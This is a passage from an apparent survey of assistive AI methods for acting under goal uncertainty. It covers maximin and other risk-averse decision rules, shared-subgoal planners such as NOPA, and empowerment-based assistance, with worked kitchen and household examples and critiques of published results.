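An assistant can set the cut-off according to the risk it may take. If it drops goals with a total probability of e and applies maximin to the rest, the person gets at least the resulting payoff with probability 1 − e. If it keeps the top three goals, for example, boiling water saves five minutes with probability 0.9. This method is close to *value at risk*, a measure from finance of the payoff reached with a chosen probability. Brown and colleagues object that value at risk ignores how bad the other cases are, which is the main danger in dropping a goal such as the kettle repair.

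The list can even be infinite. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply maximin to every reward that has a given correlation r with the written one. They measure the correlation on the behavior of a reference policy, which is a known way of doing the task. After rescaling the written reward, they show that the worst-case result of a new policy is:

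r × (its average written reward) − √(1 − r²) × √(D − (its average written reward)²)

D measures how far the new policy's behavior departs from the reference policy's. If r is 1, the written reward is the only possible true reward, and the penalty disappears. If r is 0.9, the second term has about half as much weight as the first, and if r is 0.3, it has over three times as much. In effect, r plays the same role as k, because a lower correlation allows true rewards that differ more from the written one and makes the policy more cautious.

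Liu and colleagues trained policies on five simulated tasks, including traffic control, pandemic response and blood sugar management, using five random seeds for each task. They compared their method with ORPO, an earlier method that follows the written reward but penalizes departures from the reference policy. Their policies had better worst-case results than ORPO's and stayed competitive on the true reward.

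The worst-case advantage is unsurprising, since the method optimizes worst-case performance and they used the same measure to choose r. They also scored the finished traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 sampled rewards at each of several correlations, which is a more informative comparison. The maximin policy had the highest average and the least variation over a wide range of correlations.

Another test used a narrower list, containing only rewards that combine known features such as speed and commuting time. This made the worst cases more realistic, but it reduced excessive caution only if the list's assumptions were right. The advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from the written reward.

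### Putting goals on one scale

Most of these rules compare payoffs under one goal with payoffs under another, so the payoffs need a common unit. In the kitchen example, the unit is minutes. If a designer accidentally counted tea in half-minutes, all the tea payoffs would double. The averages would then be 6.8 for fetching the tea set and 6.4 for boiling water, so the expected-value rule would switch to fetching the tea set. Minimax regret would switch too, because the maximum regret would rise to 10 for boiling water and stay at 7 for fetching the tea set. A vote wouldn't change, because the best action for tea would stay the same.

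Maximin and CVaR also need a common zero point. Suppose designers count the minutes until the person is finished instead of the minutes saved. Without help, soup takes 40 minutes and each of the other goals takes 15. Soup is now always the worst case because it takes longest. It takes 35 minutes if the robot boils water and 38 if it clears the counter, so the robot should boil water under maximin. This change of measure reverses maximin's choice even though the facts are the same, but it doesn't affect rankings by average, regret or votes.

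Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem and concluded that rewards need a reference point. They show that if an assistant measures everything against one action, that action scores zero under every possible reward, so an assistant using maximin chooses it over any alternative that is worse under even one of them. Measuring against the starting position makes a robot stay put when it is very uncertain. In their tests, the average behavior on the designer's maps worked best as a reference, probably because the test maps were similar to those maps.

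Brown and colleagues found that a policy's behavior in a small grid of white and red cells depended on what its reward was compared with. A demonstration had avoided red but didn't show how bad red was. When only the worst 5% of cases counted, a policy scored by its total reward took a shortcut through a red cell, while one scored relative to the demonstrator's reward avoided red altogether.

When no natural unit exists, Ecoffet and Lehman suggest giving each theory's scores the same spread. For goals, this means subtracting the goal's average payoff over all actions from each payoff, dividing by the standard deviation, and then weighting by the goal's probability. In the kitchen, boiling water scores 0.75, clearing the counter 0.06, fetching the tea set −0.14 and waiting −0.68. Doubling the tea payoffs does not change these scores.

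But this adjustment can't distinguish a mistake in the units from a real difference in importance. It shrinks the 300-minute delay to a kettle repair to 1.7 standard deviations, and at a probability of 2% the robot still boils water. An assistant that helps one person can often use a real unit such as time or money, and keeping that unit is safer. Ma and colleagues also choose a scale when they give every satisfied goal a payoff of 1, which makes a customer's wish for vanilla count as much as the wish to avoid dairy.

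### When caution makes an assistant useless

Caution is most justified when a mistake would be severe and hard to undo, and when the assistant has little reason to trust its probabilities. Good average results over thousands of people don't help the one person whose robot drives into lava. A worst-case rule still works if the assistant has the right goals on its list but gives them badly wrong probabilities.

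One objection to maximin is that almost any useful action is bad for somebody. If the kitchen robot couldn't clear the counter, maximin would make it wait, because boiling water wastes a minute if the person wants salad. The robot would give up an average gain of 4.4 minutes to avoid a one-minute loss, even if almost nobody wanted salad. Adding more goals to the list can lower an action's worst payoff but never raise it.

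Brown and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway and a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it could be lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be key to solving this problem.

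How much caution is reasonable depends partly on how wrong the probabilities could be. Boiling water saves three more minutes than clearing the counter if the person wants tea, coffee or soup, and three fewer if they want salad, so it is better on average unless the probability of salad is above 0.5. The robot's estimate is 0.1. Clearing the counter would be the better choice only if the true probability were more than five times that, which makes maximin hard to justify here. For the kettle repair, boiling water becomes worse than clearing the counter once the probability of a repair exceeds about 0.8%, so even a small error in the estimate can make boiling water the wrong choice.

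## Finding the steps that several goals share

In the kitchen, the robot had only four actions to compare, including boiling water. A household robot could move, open or switch on hundreds of things, so it first has to find the robust actions. It can use the candidate goals to guide this search. Each goal implies a plan, and plans for different goals often pass through the same intermediate states, called *shared subgoals*.

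### Facts that appear in several goals

To help a program respond in time, Freedman and Zilberstein (2017), in *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners*, let the planner use intermediate results while recognition of the goal is still in progress. Freedman, Fung and colleagues (2019), in *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction*, describe how this works for a program that helps with a block game. The program treats each goal as a list of facts that should be true at the end. For each fact, it adds up the probabilities of the goals that include it, and it keeps the fact if the total reaches a threshold τ:

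keep fact f if Σ P(g) ≥ τ, summing over the goals g that include f

The facts it keeps, called *necessities*, form an intermediate goal. An ordinary planner then looks for a way to reach that goal.

In the game, a person and the program take turns moving lettered blocks until a stack spells a word from top to bottom. "Mother" and "father" both end in "ther", so the bottom four blocks are the same for both. Suppose each of these two words has a probability of 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 belongs to words that share no facts with them.

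| Threshold | What the intermediate goal contains | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Nothing | Passes its turn |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.8 | The stack "ther" | Helps build it |
| 0.4 or lower | The stack "ther", with both the O and the A directly on the T | Finds no plan and passes |

The program is useless when the threshold is too high, because no facts are shared widely enough to meet it, and when it is too low, because the facts that meet it contradict each other.

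Any threshold above 0.5 prevents contradictions between two facts. If each fact belongs to goals with a total probability above 0.5, the two sets of goals must overlap, so at least one goal includes both facts. Three or more facts can still be impossible to satisfy together, because each pair may come from a different goal.

Comparing final goals also misses many useful steps. For example, the plans for a cup of tea and a bowl of soup both include a kettle of hot water, but neither goal does, and the two goals may have no facts in common.

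### Searching the predicted plans

Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, search both the final goals and the plans. NOPA, short for "Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance", controls a robot in a simulated apartment where a person is doing a chore such as setting the table. It works as follows:

1. A neural network compares the apartment's current state with its state at the start and proposes 20 possible goals.
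2. For each goal, a planner predicts what the person will do over the next 15 steps.
3. When the person acts, NOPA removes every plan that doesn't include that action. If no plans remain, or 15 steps have passed, it draws 20 new goals.
4. It lists possible subgoals, such as "the plate is on the kitchen table". These include facts from the final goals, from the predicted plans and from the apartment's initial state.
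5. It scores each subgoal, takes one step towards the best one, and repeats the process.

The score depends on the share p of the remaining candidates whose predicted plan or final goal includes the subgoal. It also depends on how many steps the person would take to reach the subgoal, L_person, and how many the robot would take, L_robot. With Puig and colleagues' weights, the formula is:

score = p × max(0, L_person − L_robot) − L_robot − 5 × (added change to the home)

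The first term is the time the robot is likely to save, the second is the robot's own cost, and the third discourages needless changes to the apartment. The third term compares the apartment with its initial state, so it becomes a bonus when the robot puts something back.

Suppose a person is setting a table, and half of the 20 plans use the kitchen table and half use the coffee table. In every plan, the person will pick up a plate 12 steps from now and put it down 15 steps from now. The robot is beside the person and the plates, holding a fork that nobody needs. Each object that is away from its original place counts as a change of one.

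| Subgoal | p | L_person | L_robot | Added change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person is holding a plate | 1.0 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The plate is on the kitchen table | 0.5 | 15 | 3 | 1 | -2 |
| The plate is on the coffee table | 0.5 | 15 | 3 | 1 | -2 |
| The spare fork is back in its drawer | 1.0 | 0 | 4 | -1 | 1 |

The handover scores 1 × (12 − 2) − 2 − 5 = 3 and the kitchen table scores 0.5 × (15 − 3) − 3 − 5 = −2, so the robot hands over the plate. This helps whichever table the person chooses, because they hold a plate at some point in every plan.

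If all 20 plans used the kitchen table, putting the plate there would score 4, and the robot would do that instead. Placing the plate would score higher than handing it over only if at least 19 of the 20 plans used the same table.

Returning the fork saves the person no time, so the first term is zero. It undoes one change, which adds 5 points, and takes four steps, which subtracts 4, so the score is 1. Once the person has the plate, returning the fork becomes the robot's best option if no other subgoal scores higher. If the drawer were six steps away, the score would be −1 and the robot would keep the fork. Facts from the initial state that are still true score zero, so the robot does nothing when every other subgoal has a negative score.

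### Where the score can mislead

The share p can overstate how likely a subgoal is. NOPA counts only the remaining candidates, so if a single plan out of 20 remains, every subgoal in it has a share of 1. The robot then acts as if it were certain, until the person does something that the plan doesn't include or NOPA draws new goals.

The 15-step limit on predictions creates another problem. If a subgoal appears in the final goals but not in any predicted plan, NOPA counts it as taking the person 100 steps. Suppose the person would need slightly more than 15 steps to put the plate on the kitchen table. Under the published formula, the score jumps from −2 to 0.5 × (100 − 3) − 3 − 5 = 40.5, and the robot guesses a table instead of handing over the plate. The formula therefore handles this kind of uncertainty well only when the person is close to finishing the subgoal.

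Reaching a subgoal sooner also doesn't always mean finishing sooner. If someone gets a plate ten steps early but then has to wait for the food, the robot has saved them little or no time, but NOPA's score would still count those ten steps.

### How well NOPA helped

Puig and colleagues tested NOPA in 100 episodes, set in two apartments that were not in its training data. The person was a simulated planner with one of 661 possible goals, which covered five kinds of chores. The robot wasn't given these five categories, although its network had been trained on 6,000 episodes of the same chores.

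Puig and colleagues measured speedup, which is the number of steps the person takes alone divided by the number with help, minus one. This differs from the percentage of steps saved. In an example from Freedman, Levine and colleagues' *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot cuts the work of making a blueberry pie from nine steps to six, which saves a third of the steps but gives a speedup of 9/6 − 1 = 0.5. In Puig and colleagues' tests, an assistant that knew the true goal reached a speedup of 1.29, which means it saved about 56% of the steps.

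NOPA had a higher speedup than all of the following assistants, none of which knew the goal:

- one that acted on the network's most probable goal
- one that picked a goal at random and kept it
- one that planned separately for each of NOPA's candidate goals and took the most common first action
- one that ignored the evidence, sampled goals uniformly and pursued their most common subgoal, an approach based on empowerment

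The comparison with the assistant that chose the most common first action is the most informative about shared subgoals, because that assistant used the same goal inference as NOPA. Two plans can share a subgoal but start differently. If one starts with the forks and the other with the plates, counting only first actions misses that both need plates. NOPA counts a shared subgoal wherever it appears in the plans.

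The comparison with the most probable goal is harder to interpret because NOPA also removed goals that didn't fit the person's actions, and this filtering alone helped a great deal. NOPA's advantage was larger when its network had learned from only 300 episodes and made less accurate proposals, as we would expect if hedging helps most when predictions are poor.

Putting objects back made the person only slightly faster. Without the term for changes to the home, the robot caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes. The main benefit of putting objects back was therefore a tidier apartment, which speedup doesn't measure.

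In a study with 10 people, each participant controlled the person in the simulation, either alone or with one of three assistants. NOPA again did best, followed by the assistant that used the most probable goal and then the one that used a random goal. NOPA's speedup did not differ significantly from its speedup with the simulated person, but with only 40 trials across four conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

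### One guess or several

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later kept NOPA's planner but changed how the robot inferred the goal. Using the same kind of household tasks, it trained small language models to propose several goals and give each a probability. A model earned more reward if its goals explained the person's actions well, plus a bonus for spreading probability over several goals.

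| How the robot inferred goals | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Several goals, with the bonus | 19.1% |
| One goal | 10.3% |
| Several goals, without the bonus | 5.2% |

All three cases used the same planner, so these results are stronger evidence for keeping several goals than the comparison between NOPA and its most probable goal. They still don't fully isolate the effect of hedging, because each version was trained separately and some may have learned to guess goals more accurately than others.

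Without the bonus, the model did worse than the one that proposed a single goal. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming overconfident in one prediction too early. A list of ten goals doesn't help the robot hedge if nearly all the probability is on one of them.

The same paper includes a simpler game, in which a person puts two colored blocks next to each other. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup in this game. Their predictions kept changing, so the assistant kept changing direction and never picked up a block before the task ended. An assistant that chooses a new subgoal at every step, as NOPA does, therefore needs a reasonably stable list of goals.

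Zhang and colleagues also tested the household assistant with 12 people. The trained model gave a speedup of 19.7%, compared with 2.6% before training and 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between the trained model and Gemini was not statistically significant. These percentages aren't comparable with the 1.29 in Puig and colleagues' tests, because Zhang and colleagues say the agents in their household setting can't see everything.

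### Measuring how much a step saves

Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, ask how much shorter the person's whole task would become if a subgoal were already complete, rather than how soon the person would reach that subgoal. Their setting is a grid of rooms with colored doors and matching keys. The person is trying to reach a particular place, and the assistant can pick up keys and open doors.

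The assistant calls each possible change, such as unlocking a door, a *subtask*. For each candidate goal, it calculates the person's shortest route now and the shortest route if the subtask were done. It then averages the difference over the goals:

expected saving(c) = Σ P(g) × [cost(g) − cost(g, with c already done)]

In one example, the person needs 17 steps to reach the red goal without help and 11 if the assistant opens the blue door. The other possible goal, the green one, is behind a different door. If the red goal has a probability of 0.8, opening the blue door saves an average of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 steps.

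Picking up the blue key doesn't shorten the person's route by itself. When a subtask doesn't shorten the route, the assistant finds the next subtask that does and gives the earlier one the same value. It therefore values picking up the key as much as opening the door.

This measure doesn't count a subgoal as useful just because the assistant can reach it first. Opening a door, for example, saves the person nothing if they have another route that is just as short. But the measure leaves out the assistant's own effort, which NOPA includes, and it doesn't test whether a sequence of subtasks would be better than the single best one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

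To update its belief, the assistant first compares the person's movements with the shortest path to each possible next subtask, then considers which goals those subtasks would lead to. The person may change their route after completing a subtask, such as opening a door, so the assistant then starts a new round of inference from its current belief.

### Hedging compared with committing

Shen and colleagues report tests on 500 problems, 100 for each number of goals from two to six. The simulated person always took the best available route and changed it when the assistant opened a door. The assistant could walk through walls, so it could get ahead of the person more easily.

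They compared their method with four others. Two assistants treated all goals as equally likely until they committed to one, and then never switched. One committed when a goal's probability passed a threshold, and the other committed after the person had taken six actions. A third assistant used the expected-saving formula but always treated every goal as equally likely, so it did no goal recognition. The fourth took the nearest key to the nearest door. The table gives the average number of steps saved.

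| Assistant | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' method | 14.42 | 9.89 | 17.01 | 15.88 | 11.57 | 13.71 |
| Commit at a threshold | 14.53 | 8.73 | 13.84 | 12.75 | 10.53 | 12.03 |
| Commit after six actions | 11.44 | 6.84 | 13.78 | 9.81 | 8.08 | 9.93 |
| No goal recognition | 13.29 | 6.34 | 12.06 | 11.06 | 8.20 | 10.14 |
| Nearest key and door | 1.86 | 2.22 | 5.21 | 5.63 | 5.90 | 4.13 |

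Without help, the person took an average of 40.04 steps. The assistant without goal recognition, which learned nothing from watching the person, saved about three quarters as many steps as the full method. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing subtasks that save time on average across the candidate goals, and goal recognition added the rest.

Committing to a goal after six actions did slightly worse overall than not recognizing the goal. The threshold method did better, and with two goals it saved as much as the full method. When there are only two candidates, the first goal the assistant clearly favors is often the right one, and it gains little by continuing to consider the other.

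With more goals, the threshold method fell behind, but its threshold was very low. It committed to a goal once that goal's probability was 0.05 above an equal share, so the threshold was 0.55 with two goals but only about 0.22 with six. Raising the threshold or allowing the method to reconsider might have improved its results. The experiment shows that committing early and permanently hurts performance, but not that hedging beats every sensible way of committing.

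The averages also don't show how often the help made no difference. The full method saved at least one step in about 65% of the problems, compared with 62% for the threshold method and 45% for the method with no goal recognition. With two goals, the threshold method saved steps more often than the full method, in 77% of problems compared with 70%.

### When the person makes random moves

Shen and colleagues then made the person choose a random action some of the time. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better.

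| Chance of a random action | No help | Full method | No goal recognition | Commit at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 54.55 | 40.84 | 44.41 | 42.52 |
| 0.1 | 63.59 | 47.29 | 49.65 | 51.34 |
| 0.2 | 75.25 | 50.55 | 51.75 | 59.62 |
| 0.3 | 90.58 | 57.69 | 60.09 | 69.32 |
| 0.4 | 112.52 | 65.35 | 69.11 | 64.11 |
| 0.5 | 143.84 | 76.18 | 78.26 | 87.07 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that their method performed best at every noise level, but at 0.4 the threshold method took slightly fewer steps (64.11 compared with 65.35). That result is odd because the threshold method also took fewer steps at 0.4 than at 0.3, even though the person's task was much harder at 0.4. It may be due to chance or an error in the table.

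The threshold method was much less useful at the other noise levels. One random step can push a goal past a low threshold, and the assistant then works toward that goal until the end. An assistant with no goal recognition can't make this mistake, and it stayed within four steps of the full method throughout. So when people behave erratically, most of the gain still comes from subtasks that are useful on average.

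### When the shared steps run out

While a person works on steps that several goals share, their actions reveal little about which of those goals they have. Freedman and colleagues mention a measure of how long this can last, *worst-case distinctiveness*, which is the largest number of actions that the best plans for two different goals can share at the start. By doing some of the shared steps itself, an assistant can bring the person sooner to the point where the plans separate and the person's next action reveals more.

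In the block game, that point comes when the stack spells "ther". The next block must be either the O or the A, so any further step helps spell only one of the two words. In the apartment, it comes when someone has to put the plate on one of the two tables.

How soon an assistant should then commit depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose the person's hands are full, so the robot can't hand over the plate. In NOPA's formula, putting the plate on the kitchen table scores 12p − 8, where p is the share of the robot's 20 plans that use that table. The score is positive only if p is above 2/3, so the robot waits until at least 14 plans use the table. If the robot were farther from the plates, the score would be lower and more plans would have to use the table before it acted.

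Shen and colleagues' formula has no such minimum, because it leaves out the assistant's effort. One of their layouts has two goals behind a red door, and the farther goal is also behind a green door. Suppose that opening the red door saves five steps for either goal, and opening the green door saves eight steps for the farther goal only. If the farther goal has probability p, the green door saves 8p steps on average, so the assistant opens the red door first unless p is above 0.625. Once the red door is open, the assistant goes to the green door even if p is only 0.1, because no other action would save more steps on average.

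This makes sense if the assistant is otherwise idle and opening an unneeded door harms nobody, but less sense if the assistant has to take something the person might need. In Freedman and colleagues' demonstration, which about fifteen conference attendees watched or tried, the program sometimes picked up a block and then failed to find a plan for its next turn. After that it did nothing, and a few people couldn't finish their word because the program was still holding the block they needed.

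The program also had a setting for how many turns it observed before helping. When it started helping immediately, it sometimes chose letters that made no sense to the person, often for words that one more observation would have ruled out. When it waited many turns, people had already done so much that the help was less useful. Some players treated the game as a puzzle about the program and began choosing moves that it could easily interpret. That makes goals easier to recognize, but the person has to do extra work to get help.

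Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the program a default goal of holding no blocks, so that the person can at least finish alone. NOPA already has a similar incentive, a bonus for returning objects to their original places. An assistant that can easily undo its mistakes can commit to a guess earlier, because a wrong guess adds only the steps needed to put things back. This works for taking a fork out of a drawer, but not for irreversible actions such as cracking an egg.

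## Helping without ranking goals at all

Assistants that search for shared steps, such as NOPA, still start from a list of candidate goals. An assistant can also work without a list by trying to increase the number of outcomes the person can bring about. If a closed door cuts someone off from most of a house, a robot can open the door without knowing where they want to go.

### Counting what the person can reach

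Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure of this kind in 2005 and called it *empowerment*. It is the channel capacity from a person's actions to later states. A channel turns an input into an output, and its capacity is the most information the output can carry about the input. Here the input is the person's actions A, the environment is the channel, and the output is the state S some number of steps later:

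empowerment = max over p of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H is entropy in bits, and p is a way of choosing actions at random. H(S) measures how varied the outcomes are, and H(S | A) measures how unpredictable they remain to someone who knows the actions. The difference is the variety the person controls. The maximum describes what the person could do, which may differ from what they will do.

If every action has a certain outcome, H(S | A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can reach. If a closed door limits a person to two of a house's eight rooms, their empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Opening the door raises it to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the person could choose between two rooms but ended up in the wrong one 10% of the time, their empowerment would be 0.53 bits. If a robot carried them to a random room whatever they did, their empowerment would be zero,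 even though they could end up in any of the eight rooms.

The result depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. Suppose the person in the kitchen can finish only the salad within five minutes, but could also finish tea, coffee or soup if the water were already hot. Boiling water then raises the number of possible outcomes from two to five, counting making nothing as one of them. Over an hour, the person could make any of the four without help, so boiling water adds no outcomes.

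Empowerment also makes some assumptions about goals. When outcomes are certain, an assistant that maximizes the number of reachable rooms makes the same choice as one that treats every room as equally likely to be the person's goal and maximizes the chance that they can reach it. The weight each room gets depends on how the designer describes the world. If the designer divides one room into a hundred floor tiles and treats each as a separate state, that room counts a hundred times.

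### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced "Assistance via Empowerment", a method for training assistants. It adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a chosen weight, to a reward for general matters such as avoiding collisions.

They first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, who always moved greedily towards a goal square. The robot could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in the successful trials in brackets.

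| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Same, but the true goal is not a candidate | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

Goal inference was clearly better when the list of possible goals was short and correct. The person trapped in the center needed almost twice as many steps with the empowerment robot, because it spent time clearing paths they didn't want. NOPA also did better than an empowerment-based approach in its household tests.

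Goal inference failed when the robot pushed a block onto the person's true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, so nothing changed until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. Du and colleagues point out that an empowerment robot would move the block, since that gives the person another square to reach. They suggest combining the methods, which could mean inferring the goal when it is clear and switching to empowerment when the person is stuck. The failures are weaker evidence against using goal lists in general than against this method, because a robot that avoided blocking any plausible goal on its list might not have got stuck.

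Channel capacity takes too long to compute for a continuous system that has to respond to people in real time, so Du and colleagues instead simulated several random sequences of actions and measured the variance of the final positions. This variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. A person who can reach only two points, ten meters apart, has a variance of 25 and 1 bit of empowerment, while a person who can reach eight points, each a meter from the next, has a variance of 5.25 and 3 bits. On the grid, an assistant using the variance freed the person nearly every time but took more steps, 6.71 on average from the center.

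The substitute still helped in a study where 20 people played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two automatic copilots, which could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained for empowerment and 17% with the other. They also said the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier, but the difference in how much control they felt wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

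Both copilots had learned from a reward for landing in the right place, so the study shows only that adding empowerment to a goal-based reward can improve training. Du and colleagues gave empowerment a weight of only 0.001. With too much weight on empowerment, the copilot tended to hover and ignore the player, because a craft can still reach many positions while it is in the air but not after it lands.

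### Measuring what people actually do

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the maximum in the formula with the person's actual behavior. Their *effective empowerment* measures how much an observer can learn about later states from a person's current action, given how that person usually acts. In the house with eight rooms, someone who visits all of them equally often has 3 bits. Someone who uses only the two rooms on their side of the door has 1 bit whether the door is open or closed, so the assistant gains nothing by opening it.

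To estimate this, they train a neural network to distinguish later states that really followed an action from states that didn't. The network learns to approximate this score:

log [P(later state | current state, person's action) / P(later state | current state)]

The score is positive if the action made the later state more likely. The assistant receives the score as its reward and learns by trial and error to make the person's actions matter more, both now and later.

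Myers and colleagues also prove a connection with what the person wants:

person's average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

As in the efficiency formula for ranking goals, β describes how closely the person follows their own interests. The bound applies if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the person can eventually reach every state, and all ways of distributing reward over the states are equally likely. The last assumption again treats goals evenly, so the theorem has little bearing on a house where people care a great deal about the kitchen and hardly at all about the cupboards. It also guarantees only a minimum, so an action that raises effective empowerment can still lower the person's actual reward.

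On the grid with two blocks, the new method did about as well as the one from 2020. With five or more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than moving blocks at random. Myers and colleagues then paired their assistant with a simulated person in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The table gives the average rewards.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Method from 2020 | Random actions |
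|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The method that inferred the person's reward was a weak competitor. In the Cramped Room, it did far worse than random actions. The results are therefore stronger evidence of progress in estimating empowerment than evidence that inferring goals is a mistake. Myers and colleagues didn't test the assistant with real people.

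### Stopping where the programmer has a choice

Coding assistants have a version of the same problem. They often begin a suggestion well, then go on to write a function the programmer didn't want. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

The training data are finished programs. Starting at a random point in a program, a language model estimates the probability of the text that follows by multiplying the probabilities of successive words or symbols. The assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch of that text whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next three words or symbols have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6. The product is 0.95 after the first, 0.90 after the second and 0.54 after the third, so with a threshold of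 0.8 the assistant learns to suggest only the first two.

Predictable text reveals little about where the program is going, so a programmer who types it has little effective empowerment at that moment. Once the assistant has typed it for them, their next action is a real choice. In effect, the assistant writes the code shared by most of the programs the person might have in mind. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate a rough approximation, and it measures only how predictable the text is, not how it affects the finished program.

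In simulations, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With a small Llama model as the assistant, this training more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. Some of the alternatives were trained to write a fixed number of words or symbols, so keeping suggestions short doesn't fully explain the advantage.

Ellis and colleagues also asked 18 people to try the assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit.

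| Measure | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Multiplying the averages suggests that each person accepted roughly 17 of its suggestions, compared with 21 from the untrained assistant. People therefore seem to have preferred the trained assistant because it interrupted them less, not because it wrote more of their code. These measures don't show whether participants solved more problems. The threshold in this study was about 0.06, much lower than the 0.8 in the simulations, so the assistant wrote well past the point where its guess was safe.

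### Influence that serves no goal

A person can have many options but want none of them. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that channel capacity has no clear meaning in terms of reaching goals. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show how badly relying on this measure can go wrong.

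In their example, a person in a hall wants to enter one of four rooms. The hall has a board of seven switches that serve none of the four goals. The robot can make either the doors or the switches work, and the person has three steps. With the switches, the person can flip one of seven or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the doors, they can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or never enter, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore activates the switches, and the person can't reach any goal. The robot makes the same choice if it counts only final states, because the board can end in 64 states and the person can end in only five locations.

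Effective empowerment avoids this mistake if the assistant has watched people pursue the four goals. People try the doors and ignore the switches, so their actions have no effect when only the switches work. When the doors work and the four goals are equally likely, their actions carry 2 bits of information.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate empowerment to *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer who sees the whole history learns about the person's goal. They prove that the following quantities never decrease from left to right:

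minimum implied by success ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

The first step assumes that no history satisfies two goals at once. If people usually get what they want, an observer can then usually identify the goal from what they got. With two equally likely goals and a 90% chance of success for each, goal revelation is at least 0.53 bits. The middle step holds because the goal can affect what happens only through the person's actions. The last step holds because empowerment is the maximum over all the ways the person could act, including how they actually act.

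None of these steps works in reverse. In the switches example, empowerment is 9 bits but goal revelation is zero. High revelation doesn't guarantee success either. If someone swaps the wires on a machine with a tea button and a coffee button, an observer who knows about the swap can infer what a person wanted as reliably as before, but the person always gets the wrong drink. A real person would probably start pressing the other button, but the proof holds their behavior fixed.

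Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, compared with 2% for a random choice. In the other environments, the state with the most goal revelation usually still ranked near the top for empowerment. Empowerment is therefore a fairly good substitute for goal revelation when every outcome might matter to someone, but it can fail completely when most outcomes matter to nobody.

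Their preferred measure, from Heitzig and Potham, goes back to goals. For each candidate goal g, the robot estimates C(g), the chance that the person would reach it if they tried, then calculates:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

When ζ is above 1, the measure favors reliable success. If ζ is 2, one goal that is certain to be achieved counts for more than two goals that each have a 50% chance. Four certain goals give 2 bits, and the useless switches add nothing. The robot doesn't have to rank the goals by probability, but it needs a list of them and a model of how the person would pursue each one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit the choice of that list, and they don't claim that any of their three measures is a safe objective on its own.

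### Goals that use up options

Reaching a goal often leaves a person with fewer options. A cook who cracks the last egg can no longer boil it. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer places to go on vacation after having a child. An assistant that maximized empowerment might discourage them from having the child, just as the copilot prevented landings when it gave empowerment too much weight.

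Research on side effects faces a similar problem, although it aims to limit damage rather than to help. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) study an agent that earns extra reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks. A robot fetching a cup then has a reason not to smash a vase on the way, because a later task might need the vase.

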